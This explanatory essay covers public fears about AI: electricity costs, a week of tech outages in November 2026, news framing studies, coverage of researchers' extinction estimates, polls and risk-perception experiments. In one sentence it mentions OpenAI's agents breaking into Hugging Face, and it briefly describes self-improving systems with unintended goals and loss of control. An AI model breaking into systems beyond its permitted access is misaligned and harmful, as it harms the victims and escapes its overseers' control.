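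Elsewhere, new demand may have held prices down. Researchers at Berkeley and the consultancy Brattle found in 2025 that states where electricity use grew most between 2019 and 2024 tended to have smaller price rises. Much of a bill pays for wires and poles, which cost about the same however much power they carry, so a large new customer can share the expense. This benefit ends once the region has to build new lines and power stations.

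The evidence supports the fear that data centres raise electricity bills in regions short of power and strain water supplies in some dry or small places. It does not show a threat to the national water supply. Data centres' national electricity use is growing rapidly, but the evidence does not establish that AI is causing a shortage or a general rise in prices.

### The outages of November 2026

A series of technology failures in one week of November 2026 led many people to suspect AI. *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (Grantham-Philips, Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, compiles what the companies and agencies said about each failure.

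| Date | What failed | Stated cause |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 11 November | Microsoft email and office tools worldwide | A hidden defect in a network fix that Microsoft had been installing since the summer |
| 13 November | Flights across the United States, for over four hours | A malfunction in the network of the Federal Aviation Administration |
| 16 November | Payments at the bank JPMorgan Chase | A software bug that affected internal hardware |
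| 17 November | Apple's music, app and support services | An internal update |
| 17 November | A classified network at the National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled maintenance, according to the agency |

United Airlines and the hotel company Marriott also had problems. The Trump administration said there was "zero" indication that the outages had a common cause or came from an attack, and the companies said much the same about their own failures. Microsoft ruled out AI and AI agents as the cause of its outage.

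The suspicion was understandable, since the failures came close together and some of the explanations were thin. Microsoft, for example, didn't say what its network fix was for. But unrelated failures sometimes cluster by chance, and people notice more of them once they start looking. Trouble signing in to a hotel website would hardly have made national news a month earlier. Jake Smith, who makes videos about politics, told the Associated Press that the outages had made people notice how much they depend on systems they don't understand. That dependence is a real vulnerability, but it would exist without AI.

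A cyberattack did reach an unclassified CIA system, and this came out while people were still discussing the outages. The person who described the breach to the Associated Press didn't connect it with the other failures, and it remained unclear who carried it out.

AI did contribute indirectly to at least one outage, according to Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. AI had helped find serious flaws in PHP, a programming language used by many of the world's websites, and the authorities had urged everyone to install fixes. Clayton said some systems did "not come back up" as expected after this patching, and that this was what had happened at the NSA.

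Organisations can't take their time over such corrections. A patch changes the faulty part of a program, so an attacker can find the fault by comparing the old version with the new one. Google reported in the same month that criminals were using AI to do this. Any organisation that hasn't yet installed the patch is then exposed, but installing it without enough testing risks breaking the organisation's own systems. The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming ‘patch wave’* describes an earlier NCSC warning to prepare for a surge of urgent updates as AI finds flaws faster.

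The evidence does not show that AI, or an AI-assisted attack, caused the outages. The better-founded worry is that AI will make hurried repairs more common, which would lead to more of the ordinary mistakes people make when they rush.

### Why records can't settle fears about future systems

Records describe AI systems and defences as they were at the time, and both can change within months. Martin (2026) wrote in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* on 22 September that software makers had been issuing patches at record rates but that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks. Two months later, the NCSC reported a marked rise that had started that September. The earlier record was therefore not proof that the warnings were exaggerated.

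The NCSC's reassurance about known weaknesses has the same limit, because it applies to attackers who use old flaws and fairly cheap models. AI can already help defenders find unknown flaws, as the PHP case shows, and good practice offers much less protection if criminals get the same ability before the patches are out. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published a week after the report of the marked rise, warns that progress in frontier models changes the risk for all organisations.

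It would be just as wrong to assume that a bad trend will continue indefinitely. The gap for young workers grew by four percentage points in a year, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they don't know whether it will accelerate, stabilise or reverse. Employers may cut more junior posts as models improve, or they may find that they have nobody to promote.

A few years without a catastrophe are weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters. Surviving until 2030 would likewise barely help show whether a 1% or a 10% forecast of extinction was more accurate. At the usual 95% confidence level, the four years since the release of ChatGPT rule out only an annual risk of catastrophe above about 53%, because a risk of that size would still leave a 5% chance of getting through all four. This calculation assumes that the risk stays the same from year to year, but people who worry about loss of control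 expect it to rise as AI systems become more capable.

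## How the news covers AI risk

Most people can't examine future AI systems, so they learn about the dangers largely from the news. Critics complain both that this coverage spreads doom and that it repeats AI companies' promises. Studies of articles published up to October 2024 found that company sources were common and predictions of doom were rare, which supports the second complaint better than the first. In September 2026, employees of AI companies themselves warned that their technology could kill everyone.

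### How researchers code a story

Framing means stressing some aspects of a subject over others, which shapes the causes, dangers and remedies that readers see. To measure it, researchers list possible frames and have trained coders sort articles by frame. In *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence*, Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker applied six frames to Swiss, German, British and American newspaper articles from November 2020 to November 2022. Three of the frames have a favourable and an unfavourable side.

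| Frame | Favourable side | Unfavourable side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Boon and bane | AI is a breakthrough that leads to a bright future | AI escapes control or ends humanity |
| Progress | AI helps with everyday problems | People use AI to cause harm |
| Economic consequences | AI brings growth or saves money | AI takes jobs or makes a country depend on others |

The other three have no fixed sides. They are scientific and technical uncertainty, ethics and morality, and public accountability, which includes calls for regulation.

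As an example, take the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* (2026). A coder would work through it like this:

1. Does the text interpret AI or only mention it? It presents AI as a threat, so it stays in the sample. (Zai and colleagues dropped 39% of their articles at this step.)
2. Which frame does it use? The subject is the end of humanity, so the frame is boon and bane.
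3. Which side does it take? The unfavourable one.
4. Who is speaking? This is harder, because a researcher at a company could count as a scientist or as a business source. The coders need a rule for such cases.
5. Does a second coder, working alone, give the same answers?

The headline comes from a post by Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He also wrote in the post that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. A headline about the missing plan would probably have been classified under uncertainty or public accountability, so two accurate headlines about one post can have different frames.

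Zai and colleagues' eleven coders scored 0.70 for agreement on frames, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If they had seven options (six frames and "other"), they gave the same answer about 74% of the time. Small differences between the shares of two frames therefore mean little.

Software can code far more articles than people can, but it makes different mistakes. When the team ran a program on the same newspapers, it attributed 33% of the voices in the debate to politicians, compared with 3% in the human coding. The program had counted everyone who was the subject of a sentence, whether or not they were expressing a view of AI. It also found more unfavourable positions than the human coders, because it missed the context.

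### Which dangers get space

In the broadest study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected 42,853 English-language articles about AI from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. They used the language model GPT-4o to find and sort the harms mentioned in them, and it found at least one in 16,312 articles, or 38%.

Half of those 16,312 articles covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and a third covered legal matters such as privacy and discrimination. Existential dangers appeared in 7.2%, and environmental damage in 1.9%. Less than 3% of all the articles about AI covered existential dangers.

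In a test on 1,060 harms, the model put about 15% in a plainly wrong category. The sample also leaves out paywalled articles, and so much of what large newspapers publish. But even if the true figure for existential danger were twice as high, it would be under 6% of articles about AI.

Coverage differed somewhat with an outlet's political leaning. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential dangers in 9.1% of their articles on harms, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Environmental damage appeared in 0.7% of right-leaning outlets' articles on harms and 2.4% of left-leaning outlets'.

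Such counts can hide large differences in what the articles tell readers. Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) looked closely at American outlets in a second study of the same period, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36% of articles on harms in right-wing outlets and 25% in left-wing ones. The right-wing outlets complained that chatbots were biased against conservatives and that Google's Gemini had drawn the founding fathers as people of colour. The left-wing outlets wrote about lenders' software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match.

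The category for unsafe or failing AI systems shows a similar split. Left-wing outlets mostly described weak systems, such as a chatbot whose safeguards users could easily break, while right-wing outlets described systems powerful enough to end civilisation. Readers of left-wing and right-wing outlets could therefore both worry about "AI safety" but mean quite different things by it.

Coverage of AI became more negative after ChatGPT's launch. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compares 400 sentences about danger, half from before the launch and half from after. Two people independently judged whether each sentence presented AI as the source of the danger or as a protection against it. One counted AI as the source in 35% of the earlier sentences and 64% of the later ones, and the other in 31% and 67.5%. Most of the increase came from sentences about particular uses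 of AI, such as fraud and cheating in exams, rather than about extinction.

The trend towards criticism had started earlier. In *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019) studied five large newspapers from 2009 to 2018 and found that as coverage of AI increased, a larger share of it was negative.

### Doom or company promises

The easiest way to check the complaint about company promises is to look at whom journalists quote. In *Disappointment or hype?*, Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026) examined 208 articles about AI that The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal published between July 2021 and June 2022. They recorded whether each article quoted people with a stake in the AI product it discussed, including university researchers developing it.

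| People quoted | Articles | Mostly benefits | Mostly costs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only people with a stake | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| People with a stake and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
| Nobody with a stake | 41 | 12% | 71% |

Four-fifths of the articles quoted someone with a stake in AI, so developers and sellers clearly had a large part in the coverage. Quoting them may not have made the articles favourable, because the subject of an article may explain both its sources and its tone. A reporter will naturally phone the company for a story about a new product and the victim's lawyer for one about a wrongful arrest.

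Journalists also criticised products in their own words. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, 38% in The New York Times still stressed drawbacks, compared with 7% in The Wall Street Journal. Over half of all the articles mentioned technical shortcomings. Grand promises were rare, and were usually a sentence or two from someone in the industry. Vicsek and colleagues found more articles about AI falling short of earlier promises than repeating them.

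Zai and colleagues found a smaller role for businesses, because they counted who put forward each view of AI and included journalists in the count. Journalists supplied 63% of the views, business sources 13% and scientists 11.5%. The favourable side of the progress frame was the most common, so the coverage in these newspapers was somewhat closer to companies' promises than to predictions of doom.

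In the three American newspapers, too, only a few of the 208 articles mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and the term "superintelligence" hardly appeared. Just five mentioned mass job losses, although job loss was already one of the main reasons Americans gave Pew for their concern about AI in 2021. This is a good reason to doubt that people simply take their fears from newspapers.

João Magalhães and Rik Smit studied AI coverage in The New York Times, the Dutch paper De Volkskrant and the Brazilian paper Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023. According to the University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama*, they found little simple hype, but all three papers treated the spread of AI as unavoidable. Magalhães argues that this served the interests of large technology companies, and that journalists should have given more space to people who want to resist the technology.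 The first point is persuasive, since readers who think a technology is inevitable have little reason to ask whether they want it. A content study can't settle how much space opponents deserve, because that is a political question.

These studies provide much less evidence on how often journalists explain the mechanism behind a danger. A tally of risks counts an article that mentions extinction in half a sentence the same as one that spends ten paragraphs on how a system might resist correction. The difference matters for informed concern because readers of the first article learn that somebody is afraid without learning why.

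### Film images

A reference to a film lets a journalist skip the explanation, because readers already know the plot. In a dissertation at the London School of Economics, Horvathova analysed how British news stories about existential risk draw on science fiction. Close reading of selected articles shows how science fiction images work but not how common they are.

News coverage of technology also draws on older stories, and researchers who study it have named frames after Frankenstein's monster and Pandora's box. Zai and colleagues chose the plainer name "boon and bane" to avoid adding to the technology's mystique.

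Films can also lead readers who find the plot silly to dismiss the technical argument for AI risk, which doesn't depend on a machine being conscious or hostile.

Journalists don't invent all the dramatic images, though. Magalhães and Smit found comparisons with nuclear weapons or climate change in all three newspapers, and AI researchers also make nuclear comparisons. One comment that a signatory attached to *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026 compared AI that improves itself to a runaway nuclear chain reaction, and another compared AI to splitting the atom.

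### "Pacing the Frontier" in the news

The statement itself is much drier. The signatories write that companies may be close to automating AI research, that this could make AI advance faster than people can understand or control it, and that competition keeps any one company or country from slowing down alone. They ask the US government to support international work on tools for pacing that research. They hedge nearly every step, writing that it is "hard to predict" how much progress would speed up and that society "may need the option to buy time". They also begin by saying that AI could make the future dramatically better.

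The list of signatories kept growing after publication and reached 1,386. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) appeared in Fortune the day after the statement. In the rest of the headline, the workers ask for help with an "AI slowdown plan". This is only slightly wrong, but a plan to slow down sounds more settled than the statement's request for tools that would make slowing down possible.

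Someone who read only the headline would have thought that AI workers wanted to slow AI down, but Nolan corrected that impression in the article. He wrote that the statement didn't ask any company to slow down yet, and quoted Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many signatories and said "they don't want a pause". Nolan also explained how AI systems could design their own successors, and why that would be more dangerous if the systems' goals differed from what their developers intended. Someone who read the whole article would have understood the mechanism fairly well.

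### The September warnings

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, announced on X that he had resigned from Anthropic. He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI, his previous employer, were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". He added that people building AI sincerely believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, but he gave no probability.

Hubinger's reply supplied one. Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse?* (2026) reproduces the posts. Hubinger agreed with Coxon, gave a personal estimate of more than 10% "within the next decade", and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but was not clearly on track to solve alignment for superintelligence. The reply therefore contained a speaker, a personal estimate, a minimum, a time limit and a reason. Over the next nine days, headline writers kept different parts of it:

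- The full headline of Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* kept the minimum, the ten years and the speaker. So did the Fox Business headline by McGreevy (2026), in *Anthropic researcher says AI has over 10% chance to 'kill all humans'*.
- CBS News left out the ten years. So did Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), but the word "believes" at least marked the figure as an opinion.
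- Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, turned "more than 10%" into "10%", so a minimum became an estimate.
- The headline by Chen (2026), in *10% Chance AI Kills Us by 2030, Warns Jacob Coxon*, on a small website, gave Hubinger's number to Coxon and combined it with Coxon's date. The article below it attributed the number correctly.
- Brown (2026), in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, dropped the number altogether. The summary for Scripps News had people in the industry saying that AI could "exterminate humanity within the decade".

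Maxwell's headline dropped the word "could", which hardly matters because "10% chance" already expresses the uncertainty. Chen's change to the date matters more. If a 10% risk were spread evenly over ten years, only about 4% would fall before the end of 2030, so Chen's headline more than doubled the risk for those years.

None of these headlines mentioned alignment or the missing plan, which were the reasons for the warning, or made clear that it was about future systems. Coxon told CNN that he feared the prospect of AI making itself more intelligent, not today's models. Maxwell did make a similar point in the summary under the headline, writing that Hubinger considered the current risks low. A headline has room for about a dozen words, so it has to leave something out. But a person who saw only "AI" and "kill all humans" could easily have thought the warning was about the chatbot on their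 phone.

Longer reports included more detail. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quoted Hubinger's explanation as well as the number, and described how AI was beginning to speed up its own development.

Some headlines were about a different danger from the one the researcher described. Paul Christiano, a longstanding AI safety researcher, wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". Chivers (2026) reported this under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, though extinction is only one possible result of losing control.

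### Quotable experts and missing dissent

Headlines about AI risk can leave out researchers' uncertainty and attribute to them predictions they declined to make. Zeteo listed nine AI experts under a headline about AI killing "us all very soon". One of them, Jason Wolfe of OpenAI, was alarmed at the pace of development and thought AI could go badly in several ways, but had written, "I don't know what my probabilities are on literal extinction".

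Hubinger's post had 40.2 million views when Zeteo reproduced it, about 80 times as many as Wolfe's and well above the 24.1 million for the post in which Coxon wrote that AI could kill everyone. Hubinger holds a more senior safety role and replied earlier than Wolfe, so giving a number can't explain the whole gap, but "more than 10%" is easier to fit in a headline than "I don't know".

On 9 September Geoffrey Hinton, whom journalists often call the "Godfather of AI", told the BBC that 10% was a reasonable estimate of the chance of extinction. When two prominent people name the same figure, their fame can make it look like the profession's view. The median estimate in the 2023 survey by Grace and colleagues was 5%, while specialists in existential risk gave 25% in 2026. The replies to Coxon were not a representative sample either, because colleagues who disagreed had less reason to write.

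None of the objections that Axios reported disputed the 10% figure. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed out that technology companies have often said one thing and paid lobbyists to do the opposite. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that the United States couldn't pause because China wouldn't. Axios quoted no researcher who thought 10% was too high, although such researchers are easy to find. Readers could therefore learn that people disagreed about the companies' honesty and about what to do, but not that experts also disagreed about the danger.

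There is reason to suspect the motives behind these warnings, because saying that a product might end the world also advertises its power, and Anthropic was planning to sell shares to the public. Drake Thomas, who works there, replied that staff were simply scared and would give up their shares for a 1% better chance of survival. Zeteo asked whether they would still do so once the sale had brought in billions. Coxon's motives are harder to question, since he had left the company and accused it of acting irresponsibly. Even so, someone who is sincerely frightened can be wrong about the odds.

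By 15 September, some of the coverage had moved from the prediction to the remedy. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, TIME, 2026) covered the struggle to turn the warnings into action, which Zai and colleagues would probably code as public accountability.

### Polls before and after

The most closely matched polls are in YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, which compares Americans' concern about AI causing the end of humanity in 2023 and in September 2026. The share who were concerned rose from 42% to 61% among liberals and went from 45% to 44% among conservatives.

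The rise among liberals is large, but the two polls were three years apart, so it can't be credited to a week of headlines. Liberals may have become more worried in 2024, or in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. If seeing coverage were enough to frighten people, conservative worry should have grown too, because right-leaning outlets mentioned existential dangers more often than left-leaning ones from 2022 to 2024, and Fox Business reported Hubinger's number prominently.

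A comparison over a shorter period shows almost no change. In February, Pew found that 63% of Americans thought AI was advancing too quickly, and AP-NORC found 64% in late September, though the two polls offered different answer choices. Opinions on extinction may have changed more, but there is no earlier figure with the same wording to compare with Quinnipiac's 73% in September.

Even perfect polls from the day before Coxon's resignation and a week after it would not isolate the effect of coverage. OpenAI also released new models that week, and company leaders issued warnings, so people may have reacted to those instead. Worry can also increase coverage, since editors notice what readers click on. Nearly everyone could have seen the story, so there is no comparison group that missed it.

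Pollsters also respond to the news. YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* opens by citing that week's warnings as its reason for looking at public opinion. News outlets then report the results, sometimes adding an explanation for them. Landymore summarised the Politico poll as proof that most Americans were "buying" what AI leaders told them, but a single poll can't show where people got their opinions. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026) reported a similar finding under a headline much closer to respondents' answers.

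Better evidence would come from interviewing the same people before and after a wave of coverage and recording what each of them had read. But people who choose to read about extinction may already differ from those who don't, so only an experiment that assigns the articles at random can isolate the effect of reading them. The University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* (2025) describes one such experiment, which found that stories about existential risk did not distract people from AI's immediate harms.

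## Experiments on how fears form and change

In the late 1970s, psychologists studying why people fear some technologies more than others asked several groups of Americans to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. Paul Slovic, who worked on those surveys, reviewed the findings in *Perception of risk* (1987). The table shows how professional risk assessors and members of the League of Women Voters, a civic organisation, ranked six of the hazards, with 1 being the riskiest.

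| Hazard | League of Women Voters | Risk assessors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nuclear power | 1 | 20 |
| Motor vehicles | 2 | 1 |
| Handguns | 3 | 4 |
| Smoking | 4 | 2 |
| Swimming | 19 | 10 |
| X-rays | 22 | 7 |

The experts' ranking closely followed estimates of how many people each hazard kills in a year. The League members' ranking didn't, and ignorance of the death toll was only part of the reason. They thought nuclear power killed fewer people in an average year than anything else on the list, but still ranked it first. Many of them expected an enormous number of deaths in a particularly bad year.

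A count of expected deaths does not distinguish between a steady toll and a rare catastrophe. Suppose one technology kills 100 people every year, while another has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of killing 100,000. Both have an expected toll of 100 deaths a year, but most people would probably be more afraid of the second.

To find out what lay people were responding to, the psychologists had them rate hazards on many scales, such as how new each one was and how much control people had over it. Hazards that seemed uncontrollable also tended to seem catastrophic, fatal and involuntary, so Slovic combined these qualities into one dimension called dread. The other dimension, unfamiliarity, covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect and poorly understood by science. Nuclear power scored high on both dimensions and bicycles low on both. Dread better predicted how risky people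 thought a hazard was and how strictly they wanted the government to regulate it.

Axios' *How the nuclear "dread" zone handicaps public support* (2019) describes a later experiment in which respondents designed a power supply that would halve emissions by 2050, using information on each technology's emissions and health risks. According to Pacific Standard's *A Majority of Americans Oppose Nuclear Power*, people chose more nuclear power when they saw these numbers without the technologies' names. The name itself put people off, but it may also have reminded them of things missing from the numbers, such as radioactive waste and nuclear weapons, so the effect was not necessarily all irrational.

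### Where AI falls on the two dimensions

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, measured both dimensions for AI. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards on scales from 1 to 7. Four of the hazards are below.

| Hazard | Overall risk | Dread | Unfamiliarity |
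| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Theft of passwords and other credentials | 6.34 | 4.47 | 2.89 |
| Malware | 6.27 | 4.73 | 2.99 |
| Generative AI | 3.94 | 4.39 | 4.50 |
| Internet browsing | 3.38 | 3.73 | 3.15 |

Generative AI was by far the least familiar hazard; the next highest unfamiliarity score was 3.56. Its dread score ranked fourth out of seven and was almost exactly average, so Carbone and colleagues overstate the result when they place it among the high-dread hazards. Only browsing had a lower overall risk rating, which also suggests that these workers did not see AI as a hazard like nuclear power.

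The respondents were rating tools such as ChatGPT, though, because the questionnaire defined generative AI as software that produces text, images or video. Machines that nobody can switch off might well have scored much higher on dread. The overall risk rating was also low partly because the comparison included malware, which is harmful by definition, whereas chatbots are mostly useful.

Workers who dreaded AI more also tended to think it riskier (a correlation of 0.47, the strongest for any of the seven hazards). How unfamiliar they found AI had almost no correlation with how risky they thought it was (−0.05), at least in this sample.

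The two dimensions may not be as separate as Slovic's early work suggested. Hussain, Mata and Wulff (2024), in *Novel embeddings improve the prediction of risk perception*, collected ratings of 1,004 risks, including AI, on nine of the traditional scales. Together the scales accounted for about 82% of the differences in perceived risk, a high share for a psychological model. But most of that came from one broad dimension close to dread, and the "new" and "unknown" scales were related to it at least as strongly as to the second dimension.

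"AI" is also too broad to have a single position on such a map. When Italian researchers asked people to rate AI applications for social risk and value, the answers fell into six groups, and respondents unexpectedly rated medical uses such as assisted surgery the riskiest. Slovic's scales may explain this, since a mistake in surgery can be fatal and a patient under anaesthetic has no control over it.

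### Feelings and memorable examples

People often judge a technology's risks and benefits from a general feeling about it, a shortcut psychologists call the affect heuristic. Brauner and colleagues note that studies of many technologies have found that people who think a technology is more useful also tend to think it is safer. In reality, riskier technologies are often more useful, because few people put up with something that is both dangerous and useless.

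Melissa Finucane, Slovic and colleagues showed in 2000 that people's feelings about a technology can come before their judgement of its risks and benefits. They told people about only the benefits or only the risks of technologies such as nuclear power. People who learned that the benefits were high often lowered their estimate of the risks, even though they had been told nothing about the risks.

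Suppose someone asks Marta, the invented bookkeeper who dislikes AI, whether it should help doctors read X-rays. She doesn't know how often the software makes mistakes, so she relies on her dislike and answers that it would do little good and a lot of harm. Henrik may know just as little about X-rays but give the opposite answer because he enjoys his work on language models. The affect heuristic could therefore explain some of the experts' optimism as well as some of the public's fear.

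In the 1970s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how common something is by how easily examples come to mind. Nieman Reports' *Understanding Factors of Risk Perception* contrasts West Nile virus, which people in some areas feared because they had heard a lot about it, with fine-particle air pollution, which worried people less than scientists thought it should.

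Anyone who has heard of a voice-cloning scam, for example, will remember it and may suppose that most victims of AI fraud lose their money this way, though such scams made up less than 1% of the AI-related losses in the FBI's figures.

Availability can also make people worry too little, because nobody can recall an AI catastrophe. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) add that people underestimate exponential growth. If an ability doubles every six months, it grows sixteenfold in two years. Someone who expects every six months to add as much as the first will predict only fivefold growth.

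### Error or good sense

Fear that is out of proportion to the risk can lead to deaths. After the attacks of September 2001, many Americans drove instead of flying, and the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer estimated that about 1,500 more people died on the roads over the following year as a result. People could make the same mistake with AI. If self-driving cars become safer than human drivers, someone who is too afraid to use one will be in more danger driving themselves.

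Slovic argued that lay people have a richer idea of risk than experts do, and that it includes legitimate concerns which a count of deaths leaves out. One of these is consent. A skier chooses to take a risk, but someone who lives beside a chemical plant may have had no say. *Data concerns undermine AI applications for climate* reports a survey in which 72% of participants named the use of personal data without consent as a negative effect of AI. That figure is probably too high, because the question came after others about privacy. Still, taking people's data without asking wrongs them in a way that expected deaths don't measure.

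Fairness is another such concern. Suppose two facial recognition systems each lead to ten wrongful arrests a year, but one system's mistakes are spread evenly over the population and the other's all fall on one minority. People have good reason to object more to the second, even though the totals are equal.

Distrust of the people in charge can be sound reasoning about risk, even when it looks like prejudice. In a Swiss survey of 2,919 people about 5G mobile networks, trust in the regulators was among the factors most strongly associated with how risky people thought 5G was. Most people can't inspect a network or an AI model, so they have to rely on somebody's word. Suppose a company puts the chance of a serious failure at 1 in a million. A customer who thinks there is a 2% chance that the company is hiding a fault, and that the fault would cause such a failure one time in 50, should put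 the risk at about 1 in 2,500.

One way to tell a mistake from a value is to give people accurate information, which should correct a mistake but leave a value unchanged. Another is to check whether people apply the value to similar cases. Someone who objects to AI because it uses data without consent should also object when an ordinary shopping app does the same. By these standards, overestimating the share of fraud that involves voice cloning is a mistake, because fraud figures can disprove it. No figure could show that people are wrong to want a say in how companies use their data.

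### What headlines about extinction do

Critics of warnings about extinction often say that these warnings draw attention away from the harm AI already does. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments that tested this claim, with 10,800 people in total. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

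Hoes and Gilardi divided participants at random into four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short introductions, one group about AI as a threat to humanity, one about its present harms and one about its benefits. The fourth group read nothing. To keep the style consistent, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how much it would matter if it happened.

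If extinction headlines distract people from present harms, those who read them should rate these harms lower than the group that read nothing. The table shows how much the headlines changed the average ratings.

| What people rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
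| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause present harms | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| The same | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of present harms | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of present harms | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| The same | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

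A p-value is the chance of getting a result at least this large if the headlines had no effect, and researchers usually count a value below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. About three or four of them would fall below 0.05 by luck even if the headlines had no effect, so they adjusted the p-values to make the test stricter.

Only one of the seven results on present harms suggests that reading about extinction distracts people from them. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter somewhat less, though the result narrowly missed the threshold. It deserves some weight, but the larger third experiment didn't reproduce it. The headlines did make AI seem more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. This effect is small, but people read only five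 headlines.

All four groups thought AI more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. But they rated the impact of existential harms, if they happened, about the same as that of present harms. Few people can think that extinction would matter no more than biased software, so respondents may have been reluctant to use the ends of the scale, as the German public seems to have been when it gave the destruction of humanity a surprisingly mild rating.

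These experiments answer the criticism only as it applies to individual readers. Parliaments and newspapers have limited time and space, so a law on extinction risk could still displace one on biased hiring software even if every voter cared about both. In the University of Zurich's announcement, Hoes said only that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

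Trippenbach and colleagues, who work for organisations that want more public engagement with AI policy, argue from similar evidence that campaigns about extinction have not led to lasting public action. They say people become more concerned when a message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, which fits the finding that present harms worry people more. But a message can mobilise people without describing the most serious danger, so this advice about campaigning doesn't establish which fears are justified.

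### News frames and trust

The length and detail of a message seem to matter. A single sentence hardly changed support for developing AI in an experiment that James Bingaman and colleagues published in 2021. Support was 58% among people who read no message about AI, 59% among those who read one sentence about its promise, and 55% among those who read one sentence about its dangers, including "the end of humanity".

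In May 2024 another American team gave part of a sample of 3,165 people a mock news article of just over 400 words. One version described AI's benefits for health care, jobs, public safety and education. The other stressed the risks in the same areas, such as pupils no longer learning to write. This time the team reported that the articles strongly influenced people's beliefs about AI and their support for developing it. However, each reader saw only one side, just before answering. Outside an experiment, someone who read about the risks would probably also read about the benefits within a week.

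Framing can also affect trust. In two experiments on science communication, 862 people read an article and 868 took part in an interactive version. Presenting AI as progress made readers of the article trust it more. In the interactive version, the same frame increased trust indirectly by making people less afraid, which is consistent with the affect heuristic. The researchers called the effects "modest but systematic".

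People's existing trust, or lack of it, may matter more than what they read in an experiment. Kleizen and colleagues tested the effect of information about government AI projects in Belgium in 2023. People's existing attitudes to government, privacy and AI affected their answers more than the information did.

### Whether arguments calm or alarm

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes at a public event at Harvard University, arguing that AI poses a risk of human extinction. The Harvard physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as the possibility that language models understand human values better because they learn from human text. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

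Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience of a public event anonymously before and after it. They used the question about extinction or severe disempowerment from the 2023 researcher survey by Grace and colleagues, but asked people to assume that companies proceed "largely unimpeded". About 180 people attended, and 89 of them answered both times.

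| Familiarity with the arguments before the event | People | Raised their estimate | Didn't change it | Lowered it | Average change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A little | 15 | 60% | 40% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 52% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 75% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert (by their own account) | 10 | 0% | 80% | 20% | −4 points |

People gave their estimates by choosing one of seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The mean estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and 61% of the audience stayed in the same range. The median rose from 50% to 70%, but this overstates how persuasive the event was, because the median could only move from one range's midpoint to another's.

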